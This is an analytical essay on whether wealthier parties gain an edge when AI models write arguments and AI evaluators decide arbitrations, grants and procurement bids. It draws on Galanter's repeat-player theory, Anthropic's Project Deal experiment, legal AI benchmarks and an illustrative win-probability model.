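# Compute Inequality Before AI Evaluators: Who Gains When Argument Quality Decides

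## How AI advocates and AI evaluators meet in a proceeding

Compute inequality before AI evaluators is a problem that arises when artificial intelligence helps both to argue a case and to judge it. Courts, arbitrators, procurement offices, research funders and online platforms have begun to use large language models to decide cases, draft decisions or score submissions. The people and companies who come before them use the same kind of model to write their arguments. Models cost money to run, and the better ones usually cost more. If an evaluator tends to favour the side that argues better, a party with more to spend may win cases that it would have lost on equal terms.

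Some people think AI advocacy widens the advantage that wealth already gives. Others think it narrows that advantage, because someone who could never afford a lawyer can now get a competent brief for very little money. A third view is that the better case should win regardless of who wrote the better prose, as long as each side can answer the other.

In a hypothetical dispute, an electrical subcontractor with six employees rewires part of an office building after the design changes midway, and bills $180,000 for the extra work. The general contractor, which has its own legal department, refuses to pay. The contract requires written notice of a claim within seven days of any change. The subcontractor's formal notice arrived on day nineteen, but its owner had sent an email mentioning extra cost on day three. Competent lawyers could disagree about whether that email counts as notice.

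The subcontractor's owner pastes the contract and some emails into a chatbot and files the second draft. The contractor's lawyers have one of the most capable models available work through four years of project correspondence and write two hundred versions of the submission. They then test the best ones against a simulated arbitrator.

The American Arbitration Association, a US body that administers private dispute resolution, already offers a forum for such a case. Its *AI Arbitrator* handles two-party commercial and construction disputes decided on documents alone, if both parties opt in. The association opened the service for construction cases in November 2025 (*AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). Each party submits a position statement, evidence and legal authority. The system summarises them, and the parties correct the summaries. It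 then analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which a human arbitrator revises and issues. The parties never see the analysis of the issues or the draft award, so they cannot point out mistakes in either before the ruling.

### Who argues and who evaluates

In an adversarial proceeding, parties with conflicting interests submit arguments to someone who decides between them. Examples include lawsuits, arbitrations, and contests for public contracts or research grants, where applicants compete for the same money. The advocate is the person or model that writes a party's arguments. The evaluator is the person or model that decides the case, scores the submissions or drafts the decision, and an "AI judge" is an AI evaluator of legal disputes. The merits are the features of a case that ought to settle it regardless of how well anyone argues them, such as the facts and the law in the subcontractor's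 claim, value for money in a tender, or scientific promise in a grant proposal.

An AI evaluator can have four roles. The most far-reaching is to decide cases, which so far happens mainly in experiments. *Judge AI* (2026) gave a language model cases that human judges had earlier decided under nearly identical conditions, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. It is less clear that this made it a better judge, since a group of students had been just as formalistic. The legal status of AI decisions outside experiments is uncertain. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* describes open questions about enforcing awards when parties agree to a machine-only decision, and a move in California to forbid arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI.

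The American Arbitration Association has its AI system write a draft for a human arbitrator to sign. How much protection the signature gives depends on how the arbitrator works. Lisa Richman and Jessica Sabbath of the law firm McDermott Will & Emery warned in Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (2026) that an arbitrator who relies on the draft without studying the evidence risks more errors, while one who studies all of it may lose the savings that justified the system. Only the second arbitrator is likely to notice if a clever submission has skewed the draft.

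AI evaluators commonly score submissions when there are many of them. The Georgia Technology Authority's *AI-Powered Vendor Evaluation Lightens the Load in Government Procurement* (2025) describes a project that applied AI to vendors' bids in the US state of Georgia from January to May 2025. In research funding, Thelwall (2026) compared language models' scores with peer reviewers' scores on 1994 applications for Swedish medical fellowships, and noted that at least one funder already uses such models to reduce reviewers' workload.

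The last role, screening, comes before any full evaluation. Carbonell Cortés and López-Verdeguer describe a pilot at the "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona, in which an algorithm flags immature proposals before peer review and suggests their removal to a human overseer. If the overseer agrees, the expert reviewers never see the proposal.

Some evaluators use AI outside these formal roles. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) cites a survey of 112 US federal judges in which more than 60% had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22% used AI weekly or daily. AI may therefore help evaluate a litigant's case without the litigant knowing.

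### Three structures

The subcontractor and the contractor are in a two-sided hearing, where the evaluator reads opposing arguments before deciding. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats each party's chance to contest the other's evidence and arguments as fundamental to a fair trial. It also lists as an unsolved problem how to keep parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who do not. In a two-sided hearing, only the gap between the advocates matters. If both companies bought the same improvement, their legal costs would rise and the expected result would stay roughly the same.

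In procurement and grant competitions, one evaluator scores many applicants. Applicants don't respond to each other's proposals, so each gets a one-sided hearing, but they compete for the same money. Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* puts the usual ratio at 5 to more than 100 proposals per award. This ratio affects how much an applicant gains from better writing. Suppose, for illustration, that scores follow a bell curve and that one applicant's AI raises its score by a quarter of a standard deviation while the other applicants' scores stay the same. With one award for every five proposals, its chance of winning rises from 20% to about 28%. With one award for every hundred, its chance nearly doubles, from 1% to about 1.9%.

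Applicants already write with AI. According to Northwestern University's *Chatbots are changing who wins research grants* (2026), proposals with stronger signs of AI-assisted writing were four percentage points more likely to win funding from the US National Institutes of Health. This is a correlation, and applicants who used AI may have differed from the rest in other ways.

In a moderation appeal, a user argues that a post the platform removed did not break a rule, and an evaluator working for the platform decides. The people the rule protects, such as the target of an insulting post, usually have no part in the appeal, even though they are harmed if the post is wrongly restored. Users who appeal are not competing with each other, so an argument that works for one takes nothing directly from another.

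### How money becomes argument

Compute is the computation used to train a model or run it on a task. A party can buy it in several forms, and the contractor's legal department used nearly all of them.

The simplest way to buy better arguments is to pay for a stronger model. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) reviews earlier research in which larger models were more persuasive, possibly up to a ceiling, and models built to reason step by step were more persuasive than others. However, price is an imperfect guide to strength, and a party that pays for a specialist product can end up with worse arguments. When Ho and Martin asked for a comparison of states' open-meeting laws, the general-purpose model Claude Fable 5 gave a more complete and accurate answer than a tool from the legal publisher Westlaw for at least seven of ten states.

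The next form is longer reasoning. A reasoning model generates intermediate text before it answers, where it can try an argument, find a flaw and start again. Users can often set a budget for this text in tokens, the word fragments that providers use to measure and bill output. With a small budget, the subcontractor's chatbot may assert that the day-three email was notice, while a larger budget lets it check the email against each requirement of the clause and prepare for the contractor's reply.

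An advocate can also use best-of-n sampling, which means generating n drafts, rating them with a scoring model, and submitting the one with the highest rating. The gain from each extra draft shrinks as n grows. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 10 drafts is on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. Going from 10 drafts to 100 therefore gains about one standard deviation for 90 extra drafts, while the next 900 gain only about 0.7. These figures assume that the scoring model ranks drafts as the real evaluator would. Where the two rankings differ, the extra drafts mostly raise the scoring model's rating rather than the evaluator's.

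Deeper research changes the evidence available for the drafts. Ho and Martin asked an AI agent, a model that can search, download and run code by itself, to determine whether a US agency had properly answered objections to the repeal of its environmental rules. The docket held 88,800 public comments. In 18 minutes the agent worked through more than 500,000 words of them and produced a memorandum with citations. But it retrieved only the top ten results of each search, apparently to reduce costs, and may have missed many relevant comments. Someone willing to pay for more results would have had a fuller record, but a reader could not easily have told the difference from the polished memorandum.

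Good research also depends on the documents the user provides. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026), a paper on AI for people without lawyers, argues that better legal models most directly benefit users who can supply inputs that a lawyer has already shaped. The subcontractor's owner did not know which emails mattered and did not upload some that did, so a stronger model would not have had them either.

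Finally, a party can use rehearsal to tailor its argument to a particular evaluator. The American Arbitration Association's *Resolution Simulator* lets one party upload both sides' materials and receive a nonbinding simulated decision. Its advertised uses include "testing strategies." The American Arbitration Association (2026) said in announcing the product that it uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator. A contractor could run the case, see which issue went against it, rewrite that passage and run the case again.

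A party can also build its own imitation of the evaluator. Antoine Smiley and Eugenie Rogers of the law firm Reed Smith, writing in Mealey's International Arbitration Report, expect parties to test and refine arguments on "shadow" models of the AI Arbitrator, and see a risk that the owners of the most sophisticated tools will gain a procedural advantage. A repeat player, meaning a party that appears before the same kind of evaluator many times, could spread the cost over all its cases. A cheaper method is to run a submission through an accessible AI tool and check whether the summary picks out the issues that help the client, as another article in the same journal advises lawyers to do.

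Rehearsal also works for human evaluators. Ho and Martin report that Neal Katyal, a former acting US solicitor general, prepared for a Supreme Court argument with an AI system that, by his account, predicted one justice's question "almost verbatim". Simulating an AI evaluator has a further advantage, because the simulation can reason the same way as the evaluator that will later read the submission. The advocate can also use it to score drafts in best-of-n sampling, which removes much of the mismatch between scorer and evaluator that would otherwise waste the extra drafts.

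### Content and presentation

Some of what the contractor bought might improve the decision. Suppose its search finds the minutes of a site meeting on day five, at which the subcontractor's foreman said the change would cost nothing extra. The minutes are relevant to whether the day-three email was a claim, and an arbitrator who never saw them would decide on a less complete record. But suppose the search finds nothing, and the winning draft out of two hundred makes the same points as the others but opens with the text of the notice clause and calls the email "a passing remark". The arbitrator learns nothing new from that draft but is still more likely to agree with it.

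An argument's content is the points it makes, and its presentation is how it words, orders and emphasises them. Suttle and Lillis make the same distinction. A novel point raises something the judge might not otherwise have considered, which plausibly improves the decision, whereas a more convincing statement of a familiar point adds no information. An evaluator must therefore be open to novel points. One that decided before reading the submissions would be immune to rhetoric, but it would also deny the parties a hearing. Suttle and Lillis write that a judge must be "persuadable, but not unduly so".

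They also devised a way to tell the two kinds of influence apart. AI advocates argued real appeals on which the human judges had split, once from the facts alone and once with a summary of the arguments made in the actual case. If stronger advocates win because they find better points, giving every advocate the summary should shrink their lead, whereas a lead based on style should remain.

In practice, presentation and content are hard to separate. A clear structure can help an evaluator grasp a relevant point that it would have missed in a muddled brief. New content can also mislead, even when it is true and relevant. Suppose the foreman's remark is genuine, but the contractor's own project manager accepted the extra cost in a later message, and the subcontractor could not afford the search that would have found it. Every point before the arbitrator is true and relevant, yet the contractor's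 discovery of the remark has moved the outcome away from the merits. New points improve decisions most reliably when both sides can search for them.

### An illustrative model

Persuadability is how much an evaluator's decision changes with the quality of the advocates when the case stays the same. Suttle and Lillis measure it by having AI advocates argue against each other on randomly assigned sides. Neither advocate gets better cases on average, so each would win half the time if the quality of advocacy didn't affect the evaluator. Pairwise persuadability is the distance of one advocate's win rate from 50%. A value of 0 means the choice of advocate made no difference, 0.25 means one advocate won 75% of the time, and 0.5 means one advocate won every time.

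A simple formula, offered as an illustration and fitted to no data, connects this to the fate of a single case:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(m + k·d)))

Here m is the merits of A's case, expressed as A's log-odds of winning when the advocates are equal (the natural logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing). The difference in argument quality is d, which is positive when A has the better advocate, and k is the evaluator's sensitivity to that difference. If k or d is zero, A's odds of winning depend only on m.

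Let A be the contractor, and suppose it would win 40% of the time with equal advocates. Its odds are 0.4 to 0.6, so m = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405. Suppose also that its advocate would win 70% of evenly balanced cases, so k·d = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.847. The sum is 0.442, which raises the contractor's chance of winning to about 61%. If its advocate would win 90% of balanced cases, k·d = 2.197, the sum is 1.792 and the chance is about 86%. Advocate win rates of 70% and 90% are both plausible. In Suttle and Lillis's tests, the strongest advocates' win rates against the weakest ranged from 63% to over 90%, depending on the AI judge.

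The same calculation for stronger and weaker cases gives the following.

| A's chance with equal advocates | If A's advocate wins 70% of balanced cases | If A's advocate wins 90% of balanced cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 32% |
| 20% | 37% | 69% |
| 40% | 61% | 86% |
| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

A moderate advantage in advocacy matters mostly in close cases and barely helps in hopeless ones. A large advantage also helps in weak cases, so that a party that deserved to win one time in five wins more than two times in three.

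The table also shows that an average win rate across easy and hard cases understates how much a better advocate helps in a close one. Suppose half of an advocate's cases have a 20% chance of winning on the merits and the other half have an 80% chance. If the advocate would win 70% of balanced cases, it wins about 64% of this mixture, because many of the cases are too lopsided for advocacy to change the outcome.

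The formula treats argument quality as a single number, although an evaluator may respond differently to content and presentation. One could replace k·d with separate terms for the two and look for an evaluator whose sensitivity to presentation is near zero and whose sensitivity to content is much higher. A low overall k would not prove good judgment. Suttle and Lillis point out that an evaluator may seem hard to persuade because it relies on its own analysis, or because it cannot tell a strong argument from a weak one and picks more or less at random. The formula also leaves out prices. Ten times the spending need not produce ten times the d, and the figures for best-of-n sampling suggest that it will produce much less.

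The two main remedies are equalised advocacy and evaluator debiasing. The first brings d towards zero by giving the parties similar means of argument, such as a common model, a compute limit or a publicly funded advocate. The second changes the evaluator or its procedure so that presentation and other irrelevant features have less effect, which lowers part of k. If the subcontractor had an advocate as good as the contractor's, the contractor's chance would return to 40% however sensitive the evaluator was to advocacy. Debiasing alone would leave the contractor with any advantage from its deeper search.

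## The case that persuadable evaluators favour the richer side

Richer parties had advantages in court long before anyone could buy compute. The best-known account is Marc Galanter's *Why the “Haves” Come Out Ahead* (1974), an essay on the American legal system whose claims researchers have tested ever since. Galanter wanted to explain how courts could apply the same rules to everyone and still leave the wealthy better off. People who argue that AI will widen the gap largely argue that it will strengthen the mechanisms he described.

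### Repeat players and one-shotters

Galanter sorted parties by how often they litigate. One-shotters, such as a divorcing spouse or someone hurt in a car accident, rarely go to court. Repeat players, such as insurance companies and prosecutors, have little at stake in any one case and can plan for the long run. Most repeat players are richer than most one-shotters, but a destitute alcoholic may appear in court repeatedly and gain very little from the experience.

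Repeat players benefit from experience before a dispute begins, because they write the standard contract. A general contractor that has fought over late claims can put a seven-day notice clause in every agreement it signs. It also has specialists on hand, doesn't have to learn the law from scratch for each case, and gets to know the people who run the court. Galanter cites a study of debt collection in which a court clerk was more receptive to the creditors' side, apparently because the clerk knew the creditors but not the debtors.

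Repeat players can also choose which cases to fight. A one-shotter usually wants to win, or to settle for a decent sum. A company that expects a hundred similar cases can settle those that might set a bad precedent and take the promising ones to judgment. By Galanter's figures, the US government, a repeat player, took to the Supreme Court about one-tenth of the defeats it could have appealed there, while its opponents appealed nearly half of theirs.

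Over time this selection shapes the rules. Galanter describes car manufacturers that faced a series of lawsuits from dealers under a new law. A manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because a favourable ruling would help it in later cases. Its lawyers could reuse and improve the same brief each time, whereas a dealer's lawyer usually started with no experience of the law. Repeat players can also lobby for rules that favour them, and they know which rules officials will enforce.

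Hiring a lawyer helps a one-shotter because the lawyer is a repeat player. Galanter thought this closed only part of the gap between one-shotters and repeat players. An insurer may give up one of its cases to protect the others, but professional ethics forbid a lawyer for accident victims to give up one client's case to help another's.

The essay's discussion of courts is the part most relevant to persuadability. Common-law courts leave the parties to find the evidence and make the arguments, and treat both sides "as if they were equally endowed" with money and skill. The more of this work a court leaves to the parties, the more it helps the side with greater resources. An AI evaluator that reads two submissions and does no investigation leaves almost all of it to them.

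### Who wins in human courts

Galanter called his essay speculative, and later studies of win rates support it only in part. Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues (1987), in *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?*, examined 5,904 decisions by 16 US state supreme courts between 1870 and 1970. The courts upheld about 60% of the rulings they reviewed, so whoever appealed was at a disadvantage. To correct for this, the researchers took each type of party's success rate when it appealed and subtracted its opponents' success rate when they appealed against it. City and state governments had a net advantage of 11.8 percentage points and business organisations one of 3.1 points. Individuals had a net disadvantage of 1.5 points, and small businesses run by their owners did worst, at 5.4 points. Wealth alone doesn't explain why individuals did better than small businesses.

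Government success dominates much of this research. *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* found that the US government had an impressive record in the federal appeals courts throughout a 64-year period. But governments may win for reasons other than better arguments. They write many of the rules, and judges often defer to them.

Szmer, Songer and Bowie (2016), in *Party Capability and the U.S. Courts of Appeals*, tried to isolate the effect of the lawyers. They scored legal teams in federal appeals from 1997 to 2002 by the number of lawyers and by the arguing lawyer's law school prestige and previous appearances. Types of party with more resources hired better teams. When an appellant's advantage in legal talent rose from one standard deviation below average to one above, its chance of winning a judge's vote rose by 8 percentage points. The effect fell to 4 points when they controlled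 for the type of party on each side, but it was again 8 in cases without the US government. When the US government appealed, its chance was about 36 points higher than a typical appellant's, even after adjusting for the quality of the lawyers.

A court's choice of cases can also create a misleading pattern. In *Party Capability versus Court Preference*, Chen, Huang and Lin found that higher-status parties before Taiwan's Supreme Court had stronger lawyers and won more often, but that the court's discretion over which appeals to hear played an important part. Lempert, reviewing the research 25 years after Galanter's essay in *A Classic at 25*, thought no one had yet shown that repeat playing mattered in litigation, or even that the "haves" came out ahead there.

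Top courts may be a poor place to look for the effect, because most parties there have capable lawyers. *The SCOTUS Tournament* (George et al., 2025) studied 7,077 US Supreme Court cases from 1970 to 2023. First-time advocates were common in the 1970s, but a small group of specialists now dominates. Experience gave an advocate "meaningful but not determinative advantages", partly because specialists increasingly face each other. Unequal representation is probably more common in ordinary civil cases. A study of such cases described by Temple Law School found that having a representative helped most parties most of the time, and that it also mattered whether the other side had one.

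### What AI would add

A company that wanted fifty more good lawyers on a case used to have to find, brief and manage them, which was hard to do at short notice. It can now rent the equivalent in compute for an afternoon. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) uses its title to mean differences in power and outcomes that arise when people have unequal access to AI agents, or agents of unequal quality or number. The paper compares running many agents at once to "directing a distributed workforce" and suggests that affluent people could use premium agents to get better results from the legal system.

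Their paper also gives reasons to expect a smaller gap. Many copies of the same agent tend to produce overlapping work, so each additional copy adds less. A cheap service may also be good enough for most purposes, even if the best models keep some advantage.

Simshaw (2022), in *Access to A.I. Justice*, describes three ways legal services could split into two tiers. People who can't afford a lawyer may have to accept inferior help from machines, while everyone else keeps human lawyers. Or large firms may combine their lawyers with expensive AI and gain an advantage over smaller firms. Or AI may change little, and people who couldn't afford legal help before still can't. Simshaw regards none of these as inevitable.

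The scenario in which large law firms use AI is closest to the worry about persuadable evaluators. Simshaw points out that large firms can hire technologists and buy products designed for their work, while small firms use cheaper software. But general-purpose models have improved a great deal since 2022, and anyone can subscribe to them. In Ho and Martin's comparison, one of these models did better than a specialist legal product.

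A greater change may come from having one AI evaluator decide thousands of cases. The creditors in Galanter's example had to get to know a particular clerk, which didn't help them in the next county. What a party learns about an AI evaluator applies wherever the same model is used. Suppose the general contractor spends $50,000 on an imitation of the evaluator, and this raises its chance of winning a $180,000 dispute by five percentage points. That is worth $9,000 per dispute on average, so the imitation pays for itself by the sixth dispute. Over a hundred disputes, it is worth $900,000. The subcontractor, with a single dispute, would spend $50,000 to gain $9,000 on average.

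The contractor could also use the imitation to choose cases, by running all its pending disputes through it, settling the ones it seemed likely to lose and arbitrating the rest. This advantage would shrink if the provider changed the evaluator often, since the contractor would have to rebuild the imitation each time, or if everyone had access to a cheap official simulator.

Advocates can already do some of this with human judges. According to *The AI Arms Race in Supreme Court Litigation May Be Asymmetric*, a 2026 commentary on TaxProf Blog, Neal Katyal's rehearsal system was trained on material including every question the Justices had asked at oral argument in 25 years. Katyal says the system also suggested a way to win over the Chief Justice. A Justice may hear 70 cases a term for more than two decades, while most Supreme Court advocates argue only five to twenty in total. Advocates therefore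 have far more material for modelling the Justices than the Justices have for modelling them.

That is mainly a gap between advocates and the court, but it becomes a gap between the parties if only one of them can pay for such a system. TaxProf Blog warns that AI "may entrench advantages for repeat players and well-resourced litigants" before courts find a response. The evidence is thin, consisting largely of Katyal's own account of one case, and the commentary suggests that Katyal may have overstated AI's role.

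The weaker side may not realise it has lost anything. Simshaw notes that people without legal or technical knowledge often can't tell when legal AI has harmed them. A losing party can read the award and the reasons for it, but can't see what award a better brief would have produced.

### Project Deal

The best direct evidence on this last point comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office traded belongings through AI agents. Anthropic gave each of them $100 to spend. In December 2025 its Claude model interviewed them about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to negotiate. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging platform for a week, and no human could intervene.

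Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants did not know what distinguished the markets. People exchanged the goods afterwards in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

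People with Opus agents got better results. In the mixed markets they completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. For 44 items that sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other, the Opus price was $3.64 higher on average. An analysis of all four markets found that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are substantial, given that the average price was about $20 and the median $12. The same seller sold the same broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 through Opus and $38 through Haiku.

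Other results are less clear. Items offered by Opus agents were about seven percentage points more likely to sell, but the difference was not statistically significant. Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent, against $18.63 when both agents were Opus. That comparison doesn't control for which items were sold, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. Even the same-item estimates may be somewhat too high, because Opus agents may have been better at finding good opportunities.

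Telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference. Aggressive sellers did get about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. In this market, at least, a person couldn't make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions. Anthropic notes that this is in some tension with another study, in which people's prompting strategies affected how well their agents performed.

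Participants hardly noticed any of this. They rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with a score near either end meaning that one side had been treated unfairly. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their purchases and sales in each market, 17 put their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

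The rankings are weaker evidence than the fairness ratings. With only 28 people, the result would have been statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if at least 20 had preferred Opus, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. The stakes were also low. A subcontractor owed $180,000 would probably look harder for signs of a bad result than someone who had sold an old bike. But Anthropic's participants could compare all four outcomes side by side, which no litigant can do.

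Project Deal tested bargaining without an evaluator, so it supports only part of the argument. It shows that people with a weaker agent can lose money without noticing, but the Haiku agents lost it by accepting worse prices. In an arbitration, the contractor's advocate has to persuade the arbitrator, and the experiment did not test whether an arbitrator would favour the stronger model. Its results are more relevant to settlement talks, where the parties' agents might negotiate directly. Galanter argued that delay and cost push many parties to settle, so a disadvantage in bargaining could affect disputes that no evaluator ever decides.

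*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites four sources, including Anthropic, as "early evidence" that parties with less capable agents lose predictably in negotiations, though one of the four, *Agentic Inequality*, is a conceptual paper with no experiment of its own. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* also predicts that AI agents will reduce some inequalities, especially online platforms' power over their users.

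### What has to be true

Money can buy outcomes in the way this argument predicts only if the advocates differ in quality, the evaluator responds to that difference, and the poorer side cannot afford to catch up.

Project Deal compared a company's best model with its smallest, which probably exaggerates the gap between parties who can choose their own models. If the subcontractor's owner subscribed to the same model as the contractor's lawyers, the remaining difference would come from how many drafts each side wrote, how deeply it researched, how much it rehearsed and what information it could access. Sharp and colleagues point out that intelligence may become cheap while databases and other tools remain expensive or closed, and that people with more relevant knowledge get more out of the same agents. The difference in argument quality may therefore persist even if everyone has the same model,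 though its size depends on how much extra compute improves persuasion.

Human judges seem to respond to better advocates, but the effect Szmer and colleagues found was modest, at 4 to 8 points. The AI judges in Suttle and Lillis's tests sometimes responded much more strongly. The two results are not directly comparable, because Suttle and Lillis set the strongest advocates against the weakest, while most lawyers in a federal appeals court are competent.

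The price condition is the most doubtful. According to Bloomberg Government's *Even Superstar Supreme Court Litigators Can't Win Them All*, clients pay top Supreme Court advocates more than $2,000 an hour for only a slight edge. One of the professors who studied these advocates said the fee is often "couch change" compared with what is at stake. The same reasoning applies to the subcontractor in a $180,000 dispute. If $300 of compute raised its chance of winning by one percentage point, it would gain $1,800 on average, and most businesses could afford $300.

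The calculation is different for small claims. For a tenant trying to recover a $600 deposit, one percentage point is worth $6, so spending $300 to gain it would be foolish. A landlord with thousands of tenants could spread the $300 over every deposit dispute it expects to have, since whatever it learns is useful in the next case. This version of the argument is stronger because it works even if the tenant has the money. Cheap models, which may help the poorest litigants most, would give the tenant a competent brief, but the tenant would still have no later cases over which to spread the cost of a better one. Someone else would have to pool many tenants' cases, as lawyers for accident victims already do for their clients.

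## The case that cheap AI advocacy narrows the gap

People who expect AI to narrow the gap between rich and poor parties think the poorer party gains far more from it. A tenant trying to recover a $600 deposit would probably never have hired a lawyer, so a cheap chatbot replaces a handwritten letter or no reply at all. The landlord already had competent lawyers, and a more expensive model only improves on their work.

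Many people are in the tenant's position. Americans file about 20 million civil cases a year, and in 75% of them at least one party has no lawyer, according to Stanford HAI's *Harnessing AI to Improve Access to Justice in Civil Courts* (2025). Many defendants in eviction and debt cases never appear, so they lose by default whatever the merits. In New York eviction proceedings in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer, a figure cited in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*.

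### Some help instead of none

The federal appeals judge Stephanos Bibas (2025), in *Lawyers’ Monopoly and the Promises of AI*, argues that the American legal system works for disputes worth about $50,000 or more and fails most people with smaller ones. Few people can pay a lawyer $200 an hour to fight an eviction, though a lawyer earning that rate may struggle to cover rent and research subscriptions. The legal profession usually calls for more free lawyers, but Bibas thinks decades of trying have shown that this won't happen, because volunteers meet only a small part of the need and courts and legislatures have refused to create a general right to a free lawyer in civil cases.

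Judge Bibas writes that AI is "probably already better than pro se litigants are", meaning people who represent themselves. He cites a news article about lawyers' divided opinions, not a test, so the claim is best read as an experienced judge's impression. Models have improved a good deal since he wrote, which makes the claim easier to believe now. Outperforming people who represent themselves is also a low bar. Bibas thinks legal help should come at many prices, just as nobody limits shoppers to organic produce or fancy restaurants.

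He doesn't expect AI to make everyone equal. He thinks the richest companies will still pay the best lawyers well in the highest-stakes cases, while poor and middle-class people gain in most other matters. He also notes that lawyers seem to make a difference in courts with formal, adversarial procedures, but it's unclear how much they matter in informal ones. If much of a lawyer's value lies in getting a client through forms, deadlines and technical rules, a cheap model could supply a good part of it without writing brilliant arguments.

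*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) reports that the self-represented share of federal civil cases rose from a long-term average of 11% to 16.8% in 2025. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the data cannot prove AI was the cause. Entering the legal system is also different from obtaining a remedy from it, a long-standing distinction that *The New Pro Se* (2026) describes.

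Cheap advocacy would narrow the gap in results as well if improvements in argument quality bring diminishing returns, good models soon become cheap, and people without lawyers can use them well. The condition about price is the easiest to check.

### What a low price buys in late 2026

The legal AI company Harvey publishes a benchmark in which an AI agent receives a folder of documents and must produce a finished piece of legal work. The agent passes a task only if its work meets every requirement on a checklist. Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives the results of 44 models on 120 unpublished tasks and the cost of running each model.

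| Model | Tasks passed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | $10.55 |
| Muse Ember | 25.0% | $0.12 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 16.3% | $7.33 |
| GLM 5.3 | 14.6% | $3.99 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 13.3% | $0.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.0% | $19.37 |

Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, and Meta's Muse Ember came second at about 1/88 of the cost. They differed by two or three tasks out of 120, which could easily be chance. They were closer still on individual requirements, where Argon met 96.3% and Ember just under 95.6%. In arbitration tasks, both met 96.1%.

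At these prices, the subcontractor could afford to match the contractor's two hundred drafts. Two hundred complete attempts at a task like these would cost $24 with Muse Ember and about $2,100 with Gemini 4 Argon. Even $2,100 is small compared with a $180,000 claim. It is far too much to spend on recovering a $600 deposit, though $24 may not be.

The results differ when false statements count against a model. Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* uses tasks from the same benchmark but gives no credit for work containing a material hallucination, an invented or mistaken statement that would mislead a reader on a point of substance. OpenAI's law-specific Astra for Law 6.2 leads, passing 20.8% of tasks at $7.33 per task. GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, passes 11.1% at $1.92. The specialist model passes nearly twice as many tasks for about four times the price, though these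 scores aren't comparable with those from Vals AI.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 shows why the hallucination check matters. It met 96% of the individual requirements, more than any other model in the top fifteen, but averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per task. The tenant might miss hallucinations that a lawyer might catch before filing.

Paying more doesn't reliably reduce hallucinations. GPT-6.2 Sol averaged 0.05 material hallucinations per task, while Claude Fable 5.2, at nearly $40 per task, averaged 0.75. A buyer can therefore get a fairly reliable model for $2 per task, but has to know which one to choose.

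Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what a provider can charge for quality that newer models have surpassed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag behind the best closed models at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills in October. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of eight to ten months on benchmarks with private questions and four to six on public ones. The longer lag on private questions may be the better guide to an unfamiliar dispute, since developers can't prepare their models for questions they haven't seen.

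So a poorer party can usually get today's best quality within a year, but by then the richer party has something newer. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at about three months, so there is little sign that it is shrinking.

These benchmarks measure whether legal work is complete and accurate, not how many more cases a party would win with the extra money. A model that meets 96% of the requirements has little left to improve, which suggests diminishing returns. But if the missing 4% includes the seven-day notice clause, the subcontractor may lose on that point alone.

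### From a poor brief to an adequate one

The formula given earlier shows the effect of diminishing returns. The subcontractor would win its case 60% of the time if both sides had equal advocates. Suppose its owner first writes the brief without help, and the contractor's lawyers are good enough to win 90% of evenly balanced cases against such a brief. The subcontractor's chance of winning then falls to about 14%.

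Now the owner uses a cheap but competent model, and the contractor's lawyers would win only 70% of balanced cases against the new brief. The subcontractor's chance rises by 25 percentage points, to about 39%. The contractor responds by buying a slightly better model, with which it would win 73% of balanced cases. That lowers the subcontractor's chance by three points, to about 36%.

All of this depends on the assumed sizes of the two improvements. If AI had improved the contractor's brief as much as the subcontractor's, the contractor would again win 90% of balanced cases and the subcontractor would be back at 14%, even though its submission would be much better than before.

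The main weakness in the optimistic view is that the gap narrows only if AI improves the poorer party's brief more than the richer party's. That is likely when one side starts with no lawyer and the other with excellent ones, but much less likely when both start with ordinary lawyers.

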